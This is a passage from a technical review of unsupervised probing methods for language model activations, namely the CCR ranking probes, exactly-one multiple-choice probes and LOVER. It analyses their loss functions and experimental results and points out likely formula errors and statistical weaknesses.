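The other CCR methods use one text per item, such as "The size of Canada is [MASK]", where the mask is a blank for the model to fill. A linear probe reads the activations x at the blank and turns them into a score:

s = σ(θ·x + b)

The probe ranks items by their scores. Scores are numbers, so if Russia scores higher than Canada and Canada scores higher than China, Russia must score higher than China. The ranking is transitive whatever the probe's weights are, even if they are random. Training the probe to be transitive would therefore change nothing.

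This contradicts part of the argument for OrdRegCCR, the most elaborate CCR method. Stoehr and colleagues write in their introduction that pairwise objectives, which compare items two at a time, and pointwise objectives, which score each item alone, don't guarantee transitivity. They present OrdRegCCR, a listwise objective, as the remedy. Their statement is correct for CCS on item pairs but wrong for the pointwise methods, because a probe trained with a pointwise method outputs a single score per item, as their limitations section explains. A loss summed over pairs wouldn't rule out cycles if the probe could judge each pair independently, but this probe ranks items by their individual scores, so its rankings are always transitive.

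Any feature that varies along a scale therefore satisfies the ordering constraints, such as how common a word is, how long it is or how positive it sounds. For the four countries, the order by area is Russia, Canada, China, United States. By population it is China, United States, Russia, Canada, and alphabetically it is Canada, China, Russia, United States. All three orders are transitive. The word "size" appears only in the prompt, and nothing in the loss connects the scores to it. Many scales can apply to the same things. For example, WikiLists, the researchers' collection of 69 factual lists, ranks countries by area, population and unemployment rate, among others.

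### Four losses for item scores

All four losses control how far apart the scores are. If transitivity is automatic, they don't need to enforce it.

The first puts the scores of two items directly into the CCS loss:

L = (s_A + s_B − 1)² + min(s_A, s_B)²

Training averages this loss over all pairs in the list. For two items it works as before, but for three, no scores can satisfy both terms. If s_A + s_B, s_B + s_C and s_A + s_C all equal 1, every score must be 0.5, and the confidence term is then 0.25 for each pair. The problem is that "Canada is large" and "China is large" aren't negations of each other. Stoehr and colleagues object that the loss enforces a hard binary decision, which suits rankings badly because the distances between items can differ, but with more than two items it doesn't enforce such a decision. For four items, scoring two at 1 and two at 0 gives an average loss of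 0.5, while scoring all four at 0.4 gives only 0.2. The lowest possible average is 0.16, with scores of about 0.66, 0.44, 0.33 and 0.26.

MarginCCR adapts the max-margin loss, a standard loss for ranking with labels. With labels, the loss would require the item that ranks higher to have a score at least m above the other. Without labels, MarginCCR calculates the loss for both directions and keeps the smaller:

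L = min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) )

Whichever score is higher, this simplifies to

L = max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

So the loss depends only on the distance between the two scores, and it is zero when that distance is at least m. The paper describes the margin as a form of confidence and says that the probe must determine which direction is more consistent across all pairs. But the directions can't conflict when each item has one score, so the formula contains only a confidence term.

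Stoehr and colleagues set m to 0.2. Scores from a sigmoid lie strictly between 0 and 1, so at most five items can be at least 0.2 apart, for example at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Six would need a span of 1, which sigmoid scores can approach but never reach. The WikiLists lists have 9.23 items on average, so a probe can't reach zero loss on most of them. For ten items, the loss summed over all pairs is at least 0.8. The loss approaches that minimum when the ten scores are evenly spaced from near 0 to near 1. It also does so when the items occupy six evenly spaced positions over the same range, with two items at each of four positions. A probe that ranks all ten items can therefore have the same loss as one that leaves four pairs tied.

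TripletCCR compares distances among three items. One of them, C, is the anchor, and d(C, A) = |s_C − s_A| is its distance from A. The loss is

L = min( max(0, d(C, A) − d(C, B) + m), max(0, d(C, B) − d(C, A) + m) )

which simplifies in the same way to

L = max(0, m − |d(C, A) − d(C, B)|)

The loss is zero when the anchor C is at least m closer to one of the other two items, A and B, than to the other. If A and B are on the same side of C, the difference between the distances is |s_A − s_B|, and the loss is the same as MarginCCR's. If C lies between them, the loss penalises C for being near their midpoint.

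If three items have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the distances from the first item are 0.3 and 0.6. They differ by 0.3, so the loss is zero with the first item as the anchor, and likewise with the last. With the middle item as the anchor, both distances are 0.3 and the loss is 0.2, its maximum. Moving the middle item to 0.3 removes this loss, since the distances become 0.1 and 0.5, but the distances from the third item are then 0.5 and 0.6, which are too close to each other. Scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 give zero loss for all three anchors.

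A ranking allows even spacing. The penalty for it comes from the original triplet loss, which uses labels to identify the item that belongs near the anchor. The penalty also leaves less room for items than MarginCCR does. Each gap must be at least 0.2 and differ from the next by at least 0.2, so two neighbouring gaps take up at least 0.6. Five items have four gaps, which would need at least 1.2, so at most four items can have zero loss. Stoehr and colleagues also add a margin term to stop the anchor and the nearer item from getting the same score, but they give no formula for it.

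The table below compares these three losses on four items, with m = 0.2. Each loss is averaged over all pairs, except TripletCCR, which is averaged over all choices of three items and an anchor. The table omits TripletCCR's additional term.

| Scores | CCS on single items | MarginCCR | TripletCCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two clusters: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
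| Evenly spaced: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Unevenly spaced: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

OrdRegCCR, the listwise method, gives each item several scores instead of one. It builds on ordinal regression, which predicts an item's rank by asking whether it is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to K, the number of items. With four countries, and 4 as the highest rank, a perfect answer looks like this.

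| | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The probe fills in the cell for item n and threshold k with

s(n, k) = σ(θ·xₙ + b_k)

All thresholds share the same weights θ, and the biases b_k decrease as k grows, so the values in an item's row never increase with k. Two extra parameters determine the spacing of all the biases, which lets one probe handle lists of different lengths. An item with a higher θ·x never gets a lower rank, so OrdRegCCR is transitive for the same reason as the other scoring methods. It can produce only orders that they can also produce.

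What the loss adds is that the items should have different ranks. The columns of the table have to add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1, whichever country is in which row. Stoehr and colleagues print the loss as

L = Σₖ [ (K − k + 1) − Σₙ s(n, k) ] + Σₙ Σₖ min( s(n, k), 1 − s(n, k) )

where the first sum over k stops at K − 1. The second part, the confidence term, pushes each cell towards 0 or 1. The first part is the consistency term, and as printed it has neither a square nor an absolute value around the bracket. A column that adds up to too much then lowers the loss instead of raising it.

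The missing square or absolute value matters for lists of five or more. Suppose a probe places one item far below the other four, so that the matrix has four rows of ones and one row of zeros. Every column adds up to 4, while the targets for the first four columns are 5, 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting the sums from the targets gives 1, 0, −1 and −2, which total −2. A correct ranking has a total of 0, so the printed loss is lower for this probe, even though it ranks almost nothing. Squaring the differences gives this probe a loss of 6 and keeps the correct ranking at 0. The paper describes the term as encouraging the columns to reach their targets, which requires a square or an absolute value, so the omission is probably an error in the formula.

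Even when the table is square, the probe can't match it exactly. Normalising each list makes θ·x average zero over its items, and the paper also centres the biases in its appendix so that they average zero. The last 1s in the four rows use each country once and each threshold once, so their totals before the sigmoid add up to zero and can't all be positive. At least one of those cells must therefore be 0.5 or below. This changes little, because a probe can give the United States a row of zeros and keep the other rows as they are, which still leaves four different ranks.

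### Every order has the same loss

Like the exactly-one losses, the four losses for scored items don't change when two items exchange scores, because each loss adds up the same expression over every pair, triple or item in a list. The losses therefore determine the set of scores but not which item gets each score. For example, if scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 have zero loss for Russia, Canada, China and the United States in that order, they also have zero loss in the other 23 orders.

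Reversal is one of these rearrangements. In multiple choice, the imbalance between one true option and several false ones rules out a fully reversed probe. Rankings have no such imbalance, because reversing a valid order gives another valid order. The n! orders therefore form n!/2 mirror-image pairs, or 60 pairs for five items. For MarginCCR and TripletCCR, changing the signs of θ and b reverses the ranking without changing the loss, since every score s becomes 1 − s and all the distances between scores stay the same.

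Stoehr and colleagues accept this ambiguity and treat A > B > C as the same ranking as C > B > A. They argue that it is less of a problem than for CCS because one can read the order directly off the scores. That is reasonable when someone knows the order of at least one pair, since knowing that Russia is larger than Canada settles the direction of the whole list. If nobody knows anything about the list, the direction remains open.

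It also raises chance performance well above 50%, because the researchers score whichever direction fits the labels better, as in the CCS tests. If they choose the better direction for each list separately, a random order of five items has 66% of its pairs in the right order on average, and a random order of ten items has about 60%.

### One direction for many lists

The losses allow every order, but a linear probe might not be able to produce them all. It ranks items by θ·x, which amounts to projecting the activations onto a line. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, studied how many orders of n points one can get by changing the line. The number depends on the dimension of the space. In a plane, each pair of points changes places twice as θ turns through a full circle, so a probe can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 orders of ten points.

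Language models have far more than two dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model and the base version of DeBERTa, on which Stoehr and colleagues tested their probes, each have 768 activations per layer. The relevant condition is affine independence, which means that the differences between the first item's activations and those of each other item are linearly independent. If x₁, …, xₙ satisfy it, the equations

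θ·(xᵢ − x₁) = tᵢ − t₁, for i = 2, …, n

have a solution θ for any target values t₁, …, tₙ, and a suitable bias b then makes θ·xᵢ + b equal to tᵢ for every item. The targets can be in any order, so the probe can produce all n! orders, with any spacing.

Ten items have nine differences, which will normally be independent in 768 dimensions. Normalisation doesn't change this, because subtracting the list's average shifts every item equally and leaves the differences unchanged, while rescaling multiplies each activation by a fixed factor, which keeps independent differences independent. Exceptions require a special arrangement of the items. For example, if a model placed all the countries exactly on a straight line in order of size, a probe could produce only the right order, its reverse or a complete tie. The bounds in *Ordering points by linear functionals* (2002) cover both special and general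 arrangements.

A probe trained on one short list is therefore almost unconstrained. Stoehr and colleagues see an advantage in getting many comparisons from a single list. Eight items give 28, and Burns and colleagues had found that eight comparisons could be enough to train CCS. When each prompt compares a pair of items, these are 28 separate questions with separate activations. When each prompt covers a single item, all 28 comparisons come from the same eight sets of activations, which have only seven independent differences, so the extra comparisons add no new information about the language model.

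Using one θ for many lists restricts the possible orders. If the activations again have only two dimensions, turning θ through a full circle produces all six orders of a single list of three items that don't lie on a line. Ten such lists have 6^10 = 60,466,176 combinations of orders, but they contain only 30 within-list pairs. Each pair changes places twice per turn, so one shared direction can produce at most 60 combinations. A direction that suits one list will usually put the others in a wrong or arbitrary order, unless it represents something that all the lists share.

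In 768 dimensions, this begins to matter only with many more lists. A list of n items contributes n − 1 differences, and one probe can still put each list in any order as long as the differences from all the lists are linearly independent. The dataset sizes in the CCR paper roughly indicate where the limit lies.

| Dataset | Lists | Average items | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives by intensity | 38 | 4.47 | 132 |
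| WikiLists | 69 | 9.23 | 568 |
| News entities by importance | 362 | 7.50 | 2,353 |
| Product reviews by rating | 805 | 5.00 | 3,220 |

The adjectives and WikiLists datasets stay below 768, so a single direction could in principle fit any choice of order for every list in either one. The news and review datasets exceed that limit several times over. Training may well find a simpler direction first, but a low loss across all of WikiLists would still be no evidence of a shared ranking direction. A better test uses lists that the probe has not seen, and Stoehr and colleagues train on three quarters of the lists and test on the rest.

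They offer this test partly in answer to Farquhar and colleagues, who had warned that CCS may pick up whatever feature is most prominent. The test does rule out directions that fit only the training lists. But a feature that orders every list, such as how often an item's name appears in print, carries over to new lists as easily as the intended ranking does. It would also get many pairs right, because WikiLists includes lists of the most visited museums, the best-selling musicians and the largest cities, where the items near the top tend to be the famous ones.

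## Experiments with multiple-choice and multi-answer probes

The exactly-one constraint allows K^N labelings, so experiments are needed to show which one training finds. At least two groups have trained probes with this constraint on a language model's activations. In 2023, Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer used the four options of ordinary multiple-choice questions. In 2025, LOVER used the different answers a model reaches when it solves the same problem several times.

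### Four options on small models

Zancaneli and colleagues took questions from four datasets: RACE (English exams for Chinese school students), ARC (school science), SWAG (everyday situations) and Cosmos QA (inferring what short narratives leave unstated). Their RACE prompt contained an article, a question and four options, and ended with "The correct answer for the question is option" followed by a letter. Four copies of the prompt, each ending in a different letter, made a contrast group. They had first added only the letter, but worried that the model would treat it as a random character.

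The rest of the method followed CCS closely, with separate normalisation for each letter and ten random starts. Most experiments used 1,000 questions, 750 for training and 250 for testing. For comparison, they trained a linear probe with labels (logistic regression) on the same activations. Their computing setup couldn't run several of the larger models from the original CCS tests, so they used GPT-2, DistilBERT, a small UnifiedQA, and versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

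Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right on average. With 250 test questions, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so random guessing will usually score between 20% and 30%. The exactly-one probe's averages all fall in that range.

| Experiment | Exactly-one probe | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on four datasets | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| Six models on RACE | 25.9% | 29.6% |
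| Six models on ARC | 25.5% | 29.5% |
| Four models already trained on one of the datasets | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Five model-dataset pairs, 5,000 questions | 24.6% | 31.1% |

The labeled probes did little better, so most of these activations contained hardly any linear signal about which letter was correct. Burns and colleagues intend CCS for activations on which a small labeled probe would be accurate, so most of these experiments don't test the constraint.

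DeBERTa is the exception. Its labeled probe scored 43.6% on both RACE and ARC, and 51.2% on RACE with 5,000 questions. The exactly-one probe scored 32.0%, 24.0% and 27.6% on the same three tests. The last comparison is the most informative because it has 1,250 test questions. In that comparison, the labeled probe was 26 points above chance and the exactly-one probe was less than 3 points above, so DeBERTa's representations contained information about the correct answer that exactly-one training mostly failed to recover.

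Zancaneli and colleagues then tuned the method for DeBERTa on RACE. Reducing the weight of the entropy term to 0.3 raised accuracy from 32.0% to 35.6%, while removing the term lowered it to 20.4%. Using 25 random starts gave 36.2%, the best result for an exactly-one probe in their tables. All their results above 30% come from this combination of model and dataset. The best of 44 guessing probes would score about 31%, so 36.2% probably reflects some signal, but choosing the best of 44 results by test accuracy also inflates that figure. They tuned two other combinations in the same way because these had started well, at 29.2% and 29.6%, but the two averaged 25.2% and 25.3% over the next five settings.

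These numbers are noisy. When Zancaneli and colleagues changed the weights in the CCS loss, the accuracy of the labeled probe ranged from 39.2% to 46.8%, even though the probe is a logistic regression that those weights can't affect. The exactly-one probe's accuracy varied even more with the number of random starts. It was 35.6% with ten, 26.4% with fifteen and 36.2% with twenty-five. More starts should give a lower loss, so either the noise is very large or a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a more accurate probe.

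### The 43.6% in the abstract

The project's abstract gives its accuracy as 0.436, and a later comparison with other systems gives 43.2%. In the experiment tables, both numbers appear only for logistic regression, the labeled probe. The 0.436 figure appears in five tables, always for DeBERTa, and the 43.2% figure comes from the run without an entropy term. The simplest explanation is that the abstract reports the labeled probe's accuracy as the unsupervised probe's, although 0.436 could also have come from an unreported run.

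The difference matters for the project's conclusions because Stanford AR, an earlier reading-comprehension system, scored 43.3% on RACE. The probe would roughly match that system at 43.2%, but is seven points behind it at 36.2%.

The project also directly compares the exactly-one constraint with negation. For each option, Zancaneli and colleagues wrote a pair of texts, one saying that the correct answer is, for example, "A" and the other saying that it is not "A". They ran ordinary CCS on these pairs and chose the option with the highest averaged probability. This method scored 29.6%, compared with 36.2% for the exactly-one probe.

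With 250 questions, the standard errors are 2.9 and 3.0 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 6.6 points has a standard error of 4.2 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 14.8. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't enough to conclude that the exactly-one constraint is better.

Zancaneli and colleagues say that every number averages two runs. If each run had used different test questions, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.0 and the difference would be just significant. But when two runs differ, their average number of correct answers should end in .5 about half the time (90 and 91 average 90.5). Almost every result from the 1,000-question experiments is instead a whole number of correct answers out of 250, so the second run may often have repeated the first exactly. Also, 36.2% was the best of many attempts, while the negation version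 has only one result.

The two methods differ in more than the constraint. The negation version uses eight texts per question instead of four, and it requires the model to process "not" correctly. It also has a sign ambiguity, so a reversed probe would choose the option that a correctly oriented probe would rank last. The labeled probe's accuracy in this comparison is 70.6%, far above its 43.6% elsewhere, perhaps because the higher figure counts yes-no judgments instead of choices among four options.

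### Letters as labels

In multiple-choice tasks, "B" can stand for Jupiter in one question and for photosynthesis in the next, whereas "Yes" means much the same after every question. The model therefore has to look up the option before it can represent whether the letter is correct. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, give this as a reason why both CCS and their own method, Glia, do worse on multiple-choice tasks. They give no numbers for such tasks. All 56 tasks in their evaluation have two classes, and they leave constraints for more classes to future work.

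Scoville and colleagues' experiments on labels indirectly support the explanation. Glia replaces "Yes" and "No" with descriptions such as "Right to audit" and "No right to audit". They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of all true cases that were flagged. On 38 tasks about legal contracts, restoring the original labels lowered the score from 93.4 to 86.5 with Mistral 7B and from 80.1 to 75.7 with Llama 3 8B. If "Yes" and "No" work worse than descriptions, letters that change meaning with every question should work even worse.

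Glia also changes several other parts of CCS. It uses a softmax to make the two probabilities sum to one, replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network, and trains nine probes and keeps the most confident one. Glia averaged 92.3 with Mistral and 84.5 with Llama across film and product reviews, contracts, and legal problems from online posts, compared with 69.7 and 53.6 for CCS.

Those scores use labels to choose the probe's sign. Another version first trains the probe briefly on the label texts to teach it which side is which. It scored 92.2 with Mistral but only 74.2 with Llama, so choosing the sign without labels remains a problem for some models. The legal tasks also had six labeled examples in each prompt, which makes them easier than a fully unsupervised test. Still, CCS and Glia both rely on exactly one of two answers being true, and their scores differ by 20 to 30 points,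 much more than any difference Zancaneli and colleagues found between constraints.

The answer letters can't fully explain the poor results on RACE. With the same letters, a linear probe trained with labels detected a weak signal in DeBERTa, reaching 51.2%.

### Several solutions to one problem

LOVER, the system by Wang and colleagues, does not label answers with letters. The language model generates several solutions to a problem by starting each with a different token (a word or part of a word), taken in order from the most probable, and then always continuing with the most probable next token. LOVER appends "This is a true answer." to one copy of each solution and "This is a false answer." to another, and records the model's activations at the last token of each text.

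The probe is a neural network with two hidden layers. It learns from the constraints described earlier: negation, agreement among solutions with the same answer, and exactly one true answer. For the last constraint, a randomly chosen solution represents each answer during training. After training, a solution's score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, as in CCS.

LOVER then has two ways of choosing an answer. *Max* picks the answer from the highest-scoring solution. *Sum* adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. For example, suppose six solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, while four give 15 and score 0.6 each. Under sum, 15 wins by 2.4 to 1.8. If every solution had the same score, sum would choose 12, just as a majority vote does.

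Wang and colleagues tested LOVER on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school problems) and iGSM (synthetic problems with adjustable difficulty), and two of knowledge questions, HotpotQA and MMLU-Pro. The supervised column gives results for the same probe trained with labels. All numbers are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Majority vote | LOVER, max | LOVER, sum | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
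| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 43.82 | 50.41 | 53.14 | 61.18 |
| Mistral 7B, iGSM | 34.50 | 28.75 | 41.25 | 44.50 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 76.86 | 74.24 | 77.95 | 82.96 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 41.07 | 40.36 | 41.82 | 41.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 75.96 | 70.60 | 79.97 | 83.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, iGSM | 39.00 | 39.00 | 42.50 | 43.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 81.00 | 81.04 | 83.80 | 82.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 50.58 | 52.65 | 55.61 | 55.86 |
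| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 89.46 | 83.47 | 91.43 | 92.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, iGSM | 51.00 | 48.25 | 52.00 | 54.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 83.41 | 81.41 | 82.75 | 83.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 57.00 | 59.28 | 61.24 | 61.13 |
| Average | 60.31 | 59.12 | 63.62 | 65.62 |

The sum version beats majority voting in eleven of the twelve tests, by 3.3 points on average. The exception is HotpotQA with Qwen, where majority voting is slightly better, although the paper says the sum version is the best unsupervised method in every test. Several of the gains are small given the number of test questions. HotpotQA has 458 and iGSM has 400, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly two points.

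HotpotQA is also the weakest test of the exactly-one constraint, because Wang and colleagues kept only the questions answered "yes" or "no". With two possible answers, the exactly-one constraint is the same as a negation constraint. The average gain over voting is 1.1 points on HotpotQA, 5.1 on GSM8K, 3.8 on iGSM and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options. The supervised probe also has less room to improve on the vote in HotpotQA, so these differences don't show that more options make the constraint more useful.

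### How much of the gain comes from voting

Wang and colleagues report that LOVER reaches about 95% of the supervised probe's accuracy, but majority voting, which needs no probe, already reaches 91% on average in the twelve tests above. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between voting and the supervised probe LOVER closes. The gap is 5.3 points, and LOVER closes 3.3 of them, or about 62%.

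The max version relies much less on the number of solutions that share an answer, though it still gives common answers some advantage because a larger group has more chances to contain a high score. It does worse than majority voting in seven of the twelve tests, ties in one, and is 1.2 points worse on average. So on average, the probe's scores improve results when combined with voting, but they can't replace it.

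Max beats voting by a large margin only on GSM8K with Mistral, where it scores 50.41% against 43.82%, and this result depends on the layer. Wang and colleagues trained the probe on five of Mistral's layers, and max scored 36.26% on layer 5, 37.28% on layer 15, 50.41% on layer 20, 32.16% on layer 25 and 38.80% on layer 32. The main results use layer 20, which was the best of the five on the test questions. On the other four layers, max is worse than voting. The sum version varies much less across layers, from 51.82% to 53.14%.

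LOVER's gain over voting also depends on how the model generates solutions. On GSM8K with Mistral, the gain is 9.3 points with the default procedure. Wang and colleagues found that it fell to 4.2 points when the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, and to 3.4 with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step. Overall accuracy was also much lower with these two methods, so the relative gains differ less (21%, 16% and 14%). One possible reason for the default procedure's larger gain is that different first words lead to different kinds of solution, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. A probe could then do well by recognising careful reasoning, without representing whether the answer is correct.

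Wang and colleagues applied LOVER to six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, without training it on them. It averaged 49.3%, compared with 40.1% for majority voting. But CoT-Decoding, which needs no training and scores an answer by how much more probable the model's first choice for each word is than its second, averaged 48.2%. Most of the 1.1-point difference between LOVER and CoT-Decoding comes from one task, Web of Lies, where LOVER scored 44.8% and CoT-Decoding 39.6%. Majority voting scored 25.6% on that task, well below chance for yes-or-no questions. Many solutions probably gave no answer in the required form, and a method that avoids those solutions would score higher without judging truth any better.

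### A hidden source of labels

LOVER's exactly-one constraint differs from the one in an ordinary multiple-choice probe because the number of options, K, varies by problem. If all the solutions to a problem reach the same answer, K is 1, and the loss pushes the probe to give that answer a probability of 1, as a label marking it true would. If the solutions reach five different answers, the five probabilities should sum to 1, so they average 0.2.

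The number of distinct answers is therefore a rough label for each solution, and probably a useful one, since majority voting works only because answers that many solutions share are more often correct. Unless Wang and colleagues removed the unanimous problems from training, which they don't mention doing, LOVER gets information about truth that yes-no pairs and fixed sets of four options can't provide, because every group in those settings has the same number of true texts.

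This makes the results harder to interpret. LOVER's probe may learn the features that unanimous solutions share and then score the other solutions by those features. That is a sensible way to find correct answers, but it would also train the probe to classify shared mistakes as true. Training without the unanimous problems would show how much the method depends on them.

### Removing one constraint at a time

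In experiments with Mistral, Wang and colleagues removed each constraint in turn. The last column of the table gives the full method's range of accuracies across the five layers.

| Dataset and scoring | All three | No negation | No same-answer | No exactly-one | All three, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, sum | 53.14 | 51.78 | 52.76 | 49.96 | 51.82–53.14 |
| GSM8K, max | 50.41 | 34.79 | 44.20 | 38.13 | 32.16–50.41 |
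| MMLU-Pro, sum | 41.82 | 40.07 | 41.75 | 38.15 | 41.25–41.82 |
| MMLU-Pro, max | 40.36 | 37.37 | 40.00 | 35.44 | 38.07–40.36 |

Removing the exactly-one constraint lowers accuracy the most in three of the four rows. The exception is GSM8K with max scoring, where removing negation lowers it more. That row is weak evidence about either constraint, because changing the layer while keeping all the constraints has just as large an effect. In the other three rows, accuracy without exactly-one is clearly below the range across layers.

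The paper reports no repeated training runs, although the probe starts from random weights. The only random seeds it gives are for building datasets. Accuracy can vary widely between starts. When Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy was close to zero on some datasets and 14 to 16 points on others. LOVER uses a different probe and loss from CCS, so its accuracy could vary less, but a drop of 3 to 5 points from what may be a single run is only moderate evidence.

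On GSM8K, LOVER with sum scoring beat majority voting by 6.1 points without the exactly-one constraint and by 9.3 points with it, so the constraint accounts for about a third of the gain. On MMLU-Pro, LOVER without the constraint scored 2.9 points below majority voting. The exact form of the loss seems to matter less. On GSM8K, the version based on the product t-norm scored 52.99% with sum scoring, almost the same as the default loss, and 46.39% with max scoring, four points below the default loss with max scoring.

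### Would normalisation have prevented the collapse?

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the collapse described earlier, in which the probe classifies every text with "This is a true answer." as true and every text with "This is a false answer." as false. This satisfies both the same-answer constraint and the negation constraint, and every solution gets a score of 1.

Removing negation causes the opposite problem, because the probe tends to ignore the added sentence and give both copies the same probability p. The score is then (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for every solution, so averaging removes any information about truth that p contained.

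Neither collapse can have been complete. If all solutions had the same score, sum scoring would match majority voting, apart from ties, at 43.82% on GSM8K and 41.07% on MMLU-Pro. Without the exactly-one constraint, it actually reached 49.96% and 38.15%, so the probe must still have distinguished between solutions, which helped on GSM8K and hurt on MMLU-Pro.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises the two kinds of text separately before training an unsupervised probe, but Wang and colleagues mention no such step. With a linear probe, that normalisation alone would have ruled out a complete version of the first collapse on the training texts.

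LOVER's probe is nonlinear, so normalisation gives no such guarantee. The probe could still use correlations between activations to identify which sentence LOVER had added. These correlations are harder to learn than a shift in the average, so normalisation would probably have made the collapse less likely, but no one seems to have tested it on LOVER.

The ablation can't show whether the exactly-one constraint helps by excluding wrong answers that negation allows or just by substituting for normalisation. A fairer test would normalise the activations and then train with and without the constraint. Ordinary CCS would also have been a useful baseline. Wang and colleagues say that CCS can only handle yes-no questions, but whether a given solution is correct is a yes-no question, and LOVER already produces the pair of texts that CCS needs.

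### When no solution is correct

The exactly-one constraint assumes that one of the model's answers is right. When all of them are wrong, every probability should be 0, but the loss pushes one towards 1. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by reporting that Qwen, with ten solutions per problem, has a "P@10 accuracy" of 91.43% on GSM8K. That metric is normally the share of problems for which at least one of the ten solutions is correct.

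If the ten solutions are the ones in the main experiment, the reported number is too low to be the share of problems with a right answer among them. The supervised probe chose the right answer for 92.11% of the problems, so the true share would be at least that high, and the assumption would fail for at most 8% of the problems. The reported number matches LOVER's accuracy on GSM8K with Qwen to two decimal places, so it may be that accuracy, mislabeled.

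GSM8K with Qwen is the easiest test in the table, however. For the others, the paper doesn't report how often the ten solutions include a correct answer. The supervised accuracies only show that this share is at least 44.50% on iGSM with Mistral and 41.93% on MMLU-Pro. The actual share may be far higher, since the supervised probe makes mistakes too. If it isn't, the constraint marks a wrong answer as true in many training problems. LOVER's gain over voting on iGSM with Mistral does shrink as problems get harder, from 12 points for problems with at most two operations to 3 points for those with up to sixteen. This is weak evidence that the gain shrinks because the constraint's assumption fails, since there are only 100 problems at each level and there is less room for improvement when few solutions are correct.

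Ordinary multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they include a correct option. For open-ended questions, one could add the option "none of these answers is correct", which would make the constraint true again. The probe would then have to judge a statement about all the answers, but each of LOVER's texts contains only one solution.

### Work since then

Later work on CCS has mostly used pairs of statements. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that contains the original method, an improved version and a faster alternative called VINC. VINC looks for a direction along which activations vary a lot, the two statements in a pair vary in opposite ways, and paraphrases have similar values. The paper describes no version of these methods for larger groups of answers.

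In the closest extension, Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with a calculation that needs no random start. This calculation finds directions along which the activations vary a lot from text to text but the sum of each pair varies little. Truth cancels out of the sum if one text in every pair is true and the other is false. They extend the method from two texts to four by placing a city in the right or wrong country, with or without "not", and find separate directions for truth and negation in Llama 2.

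The same calculation could work for multiple choice. In a group of four options, one text is always true and three are false, so the sum of the four should vary little along a direction that represents truth, if the model represents all wrong options as about equally false. Schouten and Bloem don't try this, but their data include COPA, a two-option task that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event and labels the options "choice 1" and "choice 2". On COPA, CCS averaged 59% with activations taken at the choice number and 48% with activations taken at the full stop after it.

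## Experiments with ranking probes

Any order of a list can have the same loss as the correct one, so experiments are needed to show which order training finds. In 2023, Stoehr and colleagues compared CCR probes with prompting, which means asking the model in words and reading its output. They tested both methods on two small language models, DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). They also prompted the larger MPT-7B (7 billion) but did not train probes on it.

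### The lists and the prompts

The experiments use six collections of lists. The researchers wrote two of them, each with two lists of six items. The first relies on the model's stored knowledge, with one list running from "horrible" to "awesome" and the other from 1 to 10,000. In the second, the prompt contains the answer, describing how popular six colours are among students or how much money six people own. The other four collections are adjectives by intensity, WikiLists, entities in news articles by importance, and product reviews by rating. WikiLists has 69 lists in one version of the paper and 14 in another.

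Stoehr and colleagues prompted the models in three ways:

- *Pairwise* prompts ask whether one item ranks above another, and the model chooses between "Yes" and "No". Without correction, a model tends to give the same answer whatever the question, so the researchers subtract the average score of each answer over all the questions.
- *Pointwise* prompts ask for a number from 0 to 10 for each item. If two items get the same number, the one for which the model scored that number higher goes first.
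- *Listwise* prompts show all the items with letters and ask for the correct order. The model picks one letter, the researchers remove it from the options, and the model picks again until none are left. Models favour some positions in a list, so the researchers shuffle the items and repeat the procedure.

Over five runs, the CCR probes ranked items better on average than prompts to the same model, and TripletCCR was the best probe. Probes on the two small models did about as well as prompts to MPT-7B, which has 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Listwise prompts did worse than pairwise prompts and, to the researchers' surprise, worse than pointwise ones. Results were lower when the answer was in the prompt than when the model had to know it, especially for DeBERTa. The paper shows the scores only in charts, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

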